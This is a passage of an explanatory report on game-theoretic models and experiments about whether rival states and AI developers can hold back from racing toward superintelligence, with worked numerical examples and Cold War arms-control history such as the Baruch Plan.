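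They illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States thought it was behind and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. The case supports the claim that a state will race if it believes it is behind but can't see by how much. But it fits the rest of the model badly, because after learning that it had a large lead, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

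A follower may also give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have stayed out of the race, under a treaty system that gives members peaceful nuclear technology in return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the follower is not very capable or if the two are only moderately hostile. China may not meet either condition, because it is a capable follower and its hostility with the United States may be more than moderate.

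### When a country would rather not speed up

These models mostly concern how careful rivals will be during a race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon ask when two countries would rather not speed up at all.

Each country chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less weight to safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

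A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that value is greater than *c*, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. A government that puts *c* at 1 accelerates whatever its rival does. One that puts *c* at 4 holds back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is more than 2/4, or one half. The required probability is always the gain divided by *c*. In the stag hunt at the start, the gain was 1, so the required probability was 1/*c*.

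In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable no matter how large *c* becomes. One country's acceleration is enough to create the whole danger, so a country that holds back alone reduces its chance of finishing first without making itself safer. Abraham and colleagues conclude that fear of catastrophe is not enough and that countries also need ways to verify each other's restraint. In a later RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

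### A model of a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming instead that the danger depends on which state wins. In their model, a state that stops alone may still finish first, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. The paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

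Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Five quantities determine what they get:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is what a catastrophe costs each state, so both get −*C*. It can be greater than 1.
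- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how far luck can overcome a difference in capability.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is therefore a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*],

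where *s*₁ is its own safety level and *s*₂ its rival's. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains as much as if its capability had risen by 1 − *s*, or 0.15.

Take two equal rivals with *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing. All the results from here on are arithmetic from the paper's formulas. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win and expects 0.5. If one races against a pausing rival, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but a win is now worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C*. With *C* = 2, each state faces these payoffs:

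| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| It races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

This is a stag hunt in which pausing requires a lot of trust. A state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79 percent chance that its rival will. That threshold falls to 48 percent at *C* = 3 and 20 percent at *C* = 5.

### The four thresholds

For each state there is one value of *C* above which it matches a rival's pause, and another above which it pauses even if its rival races. Let *L* be the probability that the state loses if both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which measures the boost from racing. (This *B* has nothing to do with the payoff *B* in the RAND model.) The state matches a pause if

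*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1,

and pauses alone if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

With two states, this makes four thresholds.

| | Matches a rival's pause from | Pauses alone from |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Leader by 0.2, *W* = 1 | any *C* | 1.35 |
| Follower by 0.2, *W* = 1 | 3.56 | about 16.4 |

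An equal rival needs a far stronger reason to pause alone, because pausing lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent.

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, because the loser then has more to lose in a catastrophe. But for any *W* above zero, an equal rival will match a pause only if the fall from losing safely to catastrophe is at least 1.59 times the fall from winning to losing. Probably the easiest way to put this to a government is to ask how much worse extinction would be than living under a Chinese or American superintelligence, compared with the difference between winning and losing.

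More uncertainty also makes states more willing to pause. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, equal rivals match a pause from 0.76 and pause alone from 2.16, because racing no longer makes victory as likely. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their formulas, however, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always builds it. *σ* therefore measures luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues measure with decisiveness.

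### Four worlds, and the trailing state

The thresholds divide the possible situations into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. Trust is the stag hunt again, and in Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, they occur at these values of *C*:

| World | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.59 | below 1.35 |
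| Subversion | never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

At *C* = 2, two equal rivals could therefore both stop if they trusted each other enough. With a gap of 0.2, the leader stops and the follower races. More trust would not change this, because the follower does better by racing even if it is certain the leader has stopped.

The trailing state is harder to persuade to pause because it has little to lose. If both sides pause, it has a 12 percent chance of winning, and a safe loss is worth nothing to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 percent. Racing also creates a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, but at *C* = 2 that is not enough to deter it. The leader already has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, so it has little need for more speed, and racing would endanger the leader itself.

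A gap of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. Its length in months depends on how much time a state saves by neglecting safety. If a state saves about five months, China's estimated lag of six to seven months is a gap of roughly 0.2.

The New Indian Express cited this model against Amodei, but it also partly supports him. Widening the gap, for instance with chip controls, makes the follower harder to persuade. At a gap of 0.4, the follower matches a pause only when *C* is at least about 4.1. But the follower also becomes much less likely to win. With *C* = 2, the risk of catastrophe falls from 6 percent at a gap of 0.2 to about 1 percent at 0.4, because the leader pauses in both cases and nearly always finishes first. A large lead makes the world safer in this model, provided that the leader pauses.

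A gap between two states can make an agreement unnecessary if both fear a catastrophe enough. At *C* = 5, two equal rivals still have to trust each other. With a gap of 0.2, the leader stops whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, prefers to stop too. Askell and colleagues' view that close front-runners make cooperation harder is right in this range. At *C* = 2 the opposite is true, because only equal rivals could both stop.

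A believable offer to share the benefits would also help. With *C* = 2 and a gap of 0.2, the follower matches a pause once *W* falls to about 0.66, meaning the loser of a safe race gets about a third of what the winner gets.

### How much rests on the assumptions

In the model, a single number, *s*, determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. If racing brings the same speed but only a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the lowest *C* at which equal rivals match a pause rises from 1.59 to about 6.8. With a 1 percent risk, it is about 38. The case for a moratorium therefore depends at least as much on the probability of losing control, on which experts disagree, as on how bad losing control would be.

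Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states put the same value on *C*. If one of two equal rivals puts it at 1 and the other at 5, both race, because the second would stop alone only if it put *C* at 8.86 or higher. A government with a less worried rival would therefore stop alone only if it were extremely worried or well ahead.

Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polling is from the United States. It shows that more people are worried, but not that either government sees the gap between losing the race and a catastrophe as at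 least 1.59 times the gap between winning and losing.

The model's "moratorium" is also closer to a careful race than to a ban. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence with perfect safety and collects the full prize. Under a real ban nobody would win, and a state that broke it would have no competitor, so it would be certain to win the race and could expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If it valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, midway between winning and losing, it would keep the ban once *C* reached about 2.3. If it valued that world at 0.8, perhaps because it is already rich and powerful, a *C* of about 0.3 would be enough. A government's willingness to accept a ban thus depends heavily on how content it is with its present position, a factor the model leaves out.

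Each state also moves only once in the model, so neither can respond to what the other does. A state that pauses can't start racing again when it discovers that its rival has cheated, which makes pausing look more dangerous than it may be in practice. Other simplifications make pausing look safer. The model has only two states, and the race ends as soon as one of them wins. In reality, the loser or a third country could go on to build its own superintelligence with less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, so a safe winner would still have reason to worry about everyone else.

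## When rivals can hold back over time

A developer that slows down this month can speed up again next month if its rival doesn't follow, and the rival knows this. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), published in the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI to a safe pace without a government making them.

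### Speed, safety and danger

At every moment, each of two developers chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing). A developer that races for one unit of time adds one unit of capability, and one that pauses keeps what it has. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances by itself at a steady rate *g*, strictly between 0 and 1.

If the more capable of the two systems gets ahead of safety, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits; until then, there is no danger. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety, at speed *g*.

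Four other quantities determine what the developers do:

- The gain from one's own progress, α, is the rate at which a developer's profits grow if it races while its rival stands still.
- The loss from the rival's progress, β, is the rate at which its profits shrink if only the rival races. It is smaller than α.
- Impatience, *r*, is the rate at which profits lose value to a developer the later they arrive.
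- The effective hazard measures how dangerous a race is. A hazard is a rate of risk, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the developers.

### What racing and pacing are worth

In one of their illustrations, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and both developers start level with safety, each earning profits at a rate of 1.

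A stream of profits that starts at 1 and shrinks at a steady rate *k* is worth 1/*k*. If both race, each developer's profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. After subtracting 3 for impatience and another 0.9 for the risk of losing everything, the stream shrinks at 2.9 and is worth about 0.345. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 0.5, but there is no risk, so the stream shrinks at 2.5 and is worth 0.40.

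Both developers therefore prefer pacing together to racing together. Racing gives them extra growth of 0.5, or (1 − *g*)(α − β) in general, but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard were below 0.5, the extra growth would be worth the risk and joint pacing could not last, because either developer could start racing and do at least as well as in a joint race, whatever the other did.

Whether a race can last depends on a higher cutoff. Suppose a developer is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader races instead of pacing, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0 here. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so β doesn't affect the leader's choice. The leader keeps racing unless the hazard is above 1.0.

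The main theorem combines the two cutoffs. A plan is stable here if neither developer could do better by changing its own behaviour, whatever position the two are in.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable, and lasting joint pacing fails |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing is stable, and racing is not |

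The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide. It exists only because each developer's progress harms the other, and it disappears if β is zero.

The theorem compares two plans. Under the racing plan, both developers always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a developer that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to wait for it. Once they are level, both keep to the speed of safety, or pause if they are slightly ahead of it.

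Even under the pacing plan, developers race if they are too far ahead of safety. Waiting means giving up growth while the danger continues, so in the example it is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units. Two developers who start at the safety threshold and race for longer than that would rather keep racing, so in this model an agreement to pace has to come early.

### Why neither side can stop a race alone

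With a hazard of 0.9, both developers would be better off pacing, yet a race between them can go on forever. Suppose they are level and one drops to the speed of safety while the other keeps racing. As in the model by Abraham and colleagues, one racer is enough to create the whole danger. The developer that slowed down loses half its growth, so its profits are worth about 0.256 instead of 0.345.

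A developer that is slightly ahead can at least gain some safe time by slowing down. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader's capability and the level of safety are both 0.20, and the rival's capability is 0.10. The leader advances only as fast as safety improves until the rival catches up, and then both race. This gives the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits. Racing from the start gives it slightly more, 0.3448, so the leader races.

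If the rival would instead join in pacing once it had caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 to the leader. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, which is the same trust problem as in the stag hunt.

At a hazard of 1.2, the leader would slow down even if it expected the race to resume, because racing is worth 0.3125 to it and a safe interval followed by racing is worth about 0.322. This is why racing at full speed from every position stops being stable above the higher cutoff.

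Another economic model from 2026 gives more reason for hope about what one company can do. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if a company in that model convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may gain. The commitment has to be convincing because, in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a rival that expects the slowdown to end has reason to keep racing through it.

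### The threat to race again

Pacing lasts in the middle range because a developer that breaks away can expect its rival to race too. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple rule is enough to sustain it. Both developers pace as long as both always have, and if either departs, both race forever. Continued pacing is worth 0.40 to a developer and a race 0.345, so it keeps pacing.

The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Carrying it out also requires much less than sabotage does, since the punisher only has to resume its own work. But the punisher loses the same 0.055 as the cheater and faces the same danger. The two governments might well prefer to forgive a violation, and if each expects forgiveness, the threat deters them less.

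If a single violation ended cooperation for good, a false alarm would start a permanent race. The pacing plan in the main theorem is milder, because the developer that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and then both can pace again.

Even without an agreement, a developer that pauses and leaves its rival alone in front has some protection. The rival has its own reason to wait for safety, since a disaster would end its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds if impatience is greater than α and safety advances at more than half of full speed.

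Cooperation isn't always safe, though. If the hazard is in the middle range and the developers are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns racing while the other waits than by pacing. This can't happen in the example, because impatience and hazard together are 3.9 and would have to be less than α, which is 2. Still, the result shows that two self-interested developers could find an arrangement that benefits them both and endangers everyone else.

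### Faster safety work and more patience

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers that keep to the speed of safety then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a hazard of 0.9 only pacing can be sustained. If *g* is 0.05, the cutoffs are 0.95 and 1.9, and joint pacing fails at the same hazard. Funding safety research can therefore make systems safer and also give rivals a reason to hold back.

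However, fast safety progress doesn't always end a race. If the hazard starts at zero and grows with the leader's distance from safety, danger builds up only slowly when safety advances quickly. Under the paper's formula, with the same values for profits and impatience, racing stays stable even as *g* approaches 1 unless the hazard rises by more than 4 per unit of distance.

Patience does not affect the two cutoffs, and it does not affect the effective hazard if the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows during the race, a patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part, which raises the effective hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit that the leader is ahead of safety, and the effective hazard is 0.9 when *r*, which is lower for more patient developers, is 3. With *r* at 2, the effective hazard is about 1.12 and racing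 is no longer stable. With *r* at 7, it is about 0.47 and lasting joint pacing fails.

A government that plans only as far as the next election is therefore harder to cooperate with than one that plans for decades, even if the two agree on the danger.

### Hidden progress

In the model so far, each developer immediately sees how capable its rival is. In reality, AI companies develop and use systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a system and deploying it. Until a system is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

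If the rival takes time to detect cheating, the cheater can race unseen until it does. The rival then starts racing too but never catches up. A longer delay gives the cheater a larger lasting lead, which makes cheating worth more. At a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, 0.377 after a delay of 0.25 time units and 0.395 after 0.5. Cheating is worth 0.40, the same as pacing, when the delay is about 0.61. If the delay is any longer, cheating is worth more than pacing and pacing breaks down.

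The longest delay that pacing can survive depends strongly on the danger. These values follow from the paper's formula, with the other numbers unchanged:

| Constant hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

How long the 0.61 limit on the delay lasts depends on the unit of time. If one unit is ten years, the hazard in a race is about 9 percent a year, and pacing remains stable with a delay of up to about six years. If one unit is a single year, the chance of disaster in the first year of a race is 59 percent, and the longest workable delay is about seven months. In both cases, a cheater that hides for the full delay gains a lead of 0.3 units of capability, which makes its profits about 36 percent higher than in an even race.

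At a hazard of 1.0 or more, racing is so dangerous that a developer whose rival paces would pace too, without any threat and even if nobody could ever catch it racing. But when progress is hidden, a race between two evenly matched developers can continue at any hazard, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to outside evaluators like those Amodei proposed. This gives their rivals less reason to fear a hidden lead.

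Delay causes a different problem if stopping is permanent. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and studies two developers that cannot restart once they stop. In this model, only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both have stopped.

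Each developer wants both to stop, but would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the two can keep racing until disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough and some further conditions hold, both eventually stop, overshooting on average by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also do harm if each developer suspects that the other might never stop. A developer loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, so one that would have stopped at once may now wait. But it also loses less by stopping first, because its rival learns of this sooner and can follow. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of trust, shortening the delay can first eliminate the chance of an early stop and then restore it.

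### Whether it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

In these models, restraint is harder when progress is hidden, but Armstrong and colleagues found that a race usually becomes more dangerous when the teams know how capable they all are. The findings come from different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict.

In the older model, teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond when a rival neglects safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each developer sees what the other does and can change its own speed. A developer has less reason to speed up if it expects its rival to notice and race in response.

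The two models also differ in what developers learn. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, chance sets each team's capability at the start, so a team with information learns how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability results from earlier choices, so a developer learns whether its rival has kept to the pace. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that the outcome could come from a process over time, and warned that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

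Knowing a rival's strength can calm a race even without an agreement, for example when the rival is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model also allows only one choice, quote Albert Einstein on the American atomic bomb. He said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Whether two governments can hold back depends on whether they would have time to respond to each other. If a few weeks of fast progress could settle the contest, a government that sees its rival speed up can do little about it, and the older model fits better. If a lead takes many months to build, openness gives each side a chance to respond and makes cheating less attractive.

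### From two companies to two states

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profit. They say only in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. For a state, α would be what its own AI adds to its wealth and power, and β would be what the rival's AI takes away.

The fiercer the rivalry between states, the closer β is to α. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the higher one stays at 1.0. Bitter rivals gain almost nothing when both race, because each one's progress nearly cancels the other's. They do better if both pace, even if the danger is small. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity makes disaster more likely. In this model, it makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger but doesn't make it easier to leave a race that has already begun.

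A government would also lose much more than profits in a catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to support if developers count the wider losses to society. However, their model leaves out the possibility of a decisive advantage. A lead brings higher profits, but the rival can always go on racing. If one side gained a decisive advantage, its rival could no longer deter it by threatening to resume the race.

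Both developers in the model also know how large the hazard is and exactly where the safety threshold is. Suppose instead that one government puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. The less worried government values a joint race at about 0.435 and pacing at 0.40, so it races whatever the other believes. Since nobody can measure how far AI is ahead of safety, two governments that both meant to pace could still accuse each other of racing.

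In the model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the developers do. In practice, developers pay for much of the research on controlling AI, so a slowdown could change how fast that research advances. If they moved researchers from capabilities to safety, *g* would rise and pacing would become easier. But if safety research needs ever more advanced systems to study, as supporters of racing argue, *g* would fall during a pause and the wait would get longer.

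*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, these firms race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed and raises the risk.

This last finding matters because *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two developers, while the United States and China each have several. When there are more than two, a return to racing punishes the developers that kept to the pace as well as the one that broke it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh do extend one result to any number of firms. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, competition can push them only a limited distance before they all stop.

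## Whether a common danger makes rivals cooperate: experiments and Cold War agreements

The models so far show when restraint would benefit the players and assume that the players will recognize this and act on it, but real people and governments may not. Nobody can test Ronald Reagan's belief that an attack from outer space would make the superpowers forget their differences, but researchers have run experiments in which groups must pay to avoid a loss that would hit every member. The Cold War also provides cases in which hostile governments faced a common danger.

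### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it, with a probability that differed between groups.

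| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 and 50 percent are easy to understand, because paying left the students no better off on average. At 90 percent, a group that paid could expect five times as much as one that didn't, but each student did best if somebody else made up the shortfall, and half the groups narrowly failed.

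The lesson for AI is that a severe danger isn't always enough to produce cooperation, even when everyone knows the odds. The specific percentages don't apply to AI, because safety cost the students half their money and the worst outcome was losing the other half. If restraint would harm a government much less than a catastrophe would, a 10 percent risk may be plenty of reason to cooperate.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that in a similar game, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, even in culturally mixed groups. Players who never intended to contribute did not respond to these messages.

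### Knowing where disaster begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what the players knew about the danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned every member €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and each pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

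In ten of the groups, the students knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the others to buy 135 could save that €6 by buying nothing, but would then lose slightly more than €15. This makes the game a stag hunt. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

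Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten succeeded. People can apparently act together without knowing how bad a disaster would be, as long as they know where it starts and expect it to be bad enough.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Another ten groups knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. On average they proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Only one group bought more than 100, which lowered its risk of disaster to 93 percent, and all ten suffered the loss. The last ten groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, also suffered it.

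This happens because uncertainty about the threshold changes what a player gains by buying one more chip. When the group is one chip short of a known threshold, buying that chip saves the player €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere across a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit. The chip costs €1, so no player has a reason to buy it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Uncertainty therefore turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all the players bought chips, but each player does better by not buying.

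### How much certainty is enough

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is more than €1, which is true for ranges narrower than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this, again with ten groups of ten for each.

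| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same games, so the new evidence is in the rows between them. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

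Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, between 140 and 160, made students more honest about their pledges but didn't save a single group. Research into where a danger begins may therefore change very little until governments know the point almost exactly.

### Which game AI resembles

AI looks much more like the game with the uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers lose control of it, or how much they would have to slow down to stay safe. The students knew the range and the odds, while governments have no agreed odds for AI. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that the earlier threshold experiments all treated uncertainty as a risk with known odds.

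Warnings about a threshold can still be useful when the threshold is uncertain. Groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate less than groups facing a known one but more than groups facing none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

The size of the loss also matters more than the experiments suggest. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the dividing line rises in proportion to the loss. If disaster cost each student €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and a range of 100 to 200 would no longer prevent cooperation. Nobody has run that version, but the formula implies that a government that expects an AI catastrophe to be ruinous can tolerate much more uncertainty about where it begins than one that expects only a damaging accident.

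Other differences make cooperation harder on AI than in these games. The students' chips added up, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, whereas a single developer that keeps racing may create the whole danger alone. A student who cheated gained only a few euros, while a state that cheats might hope for a decisive advantage.

The experiments are good evidence about incentives, since behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. But they are poor evidence about how often governments would succeed, because the players were students who risked less than the price of a good dinner and had no history of hostility and no armies or voters behind them.

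Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of crossing the threshold does not make countries cooperate, a treaty has to give them another incentive. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Once a country loses more from those restrictions than it gains by staying out, it wants to join if others do.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

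After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many officials and scientists feared an arms race that would end with cities destroyed everywhere. The United States alone had the bomb, but two of its chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had predicted in 1944 that its lead would last only three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a US State Department report of March 1946, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread these plants across several countries, so that no state would be left defenceless if the scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

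Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council to protect them. Neither side could accept going first. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while Washington would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with all bombs destroyed within three months, and wanted each country to punish its own violators.

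At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Fear of the atomic bomb got governments to discuss ideas that would normally have seemed absurd, including an American offer to give up the US monopoly on the bomb, but it did not settle who would take the first risk. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb".

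Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb with the help of spies at Los Alamos, and Stalin was extremely resistant to Western inspectors. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch's changes may also have hurt the plan's chances. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that Moscow had been cautiously interested in the milder report, and that Oppenheimer dismissed Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto mattered much, since the only real penalty for a great power was war.

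*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they should. That is true, but the plan also asked the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind. Soviet scientists would have lost their chance to learn how to build a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how. In the game-theoretic models, too, the trailing state is harder to persuade.

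### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to war. Messages between them travelled slowly, and one long letter in which Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy.

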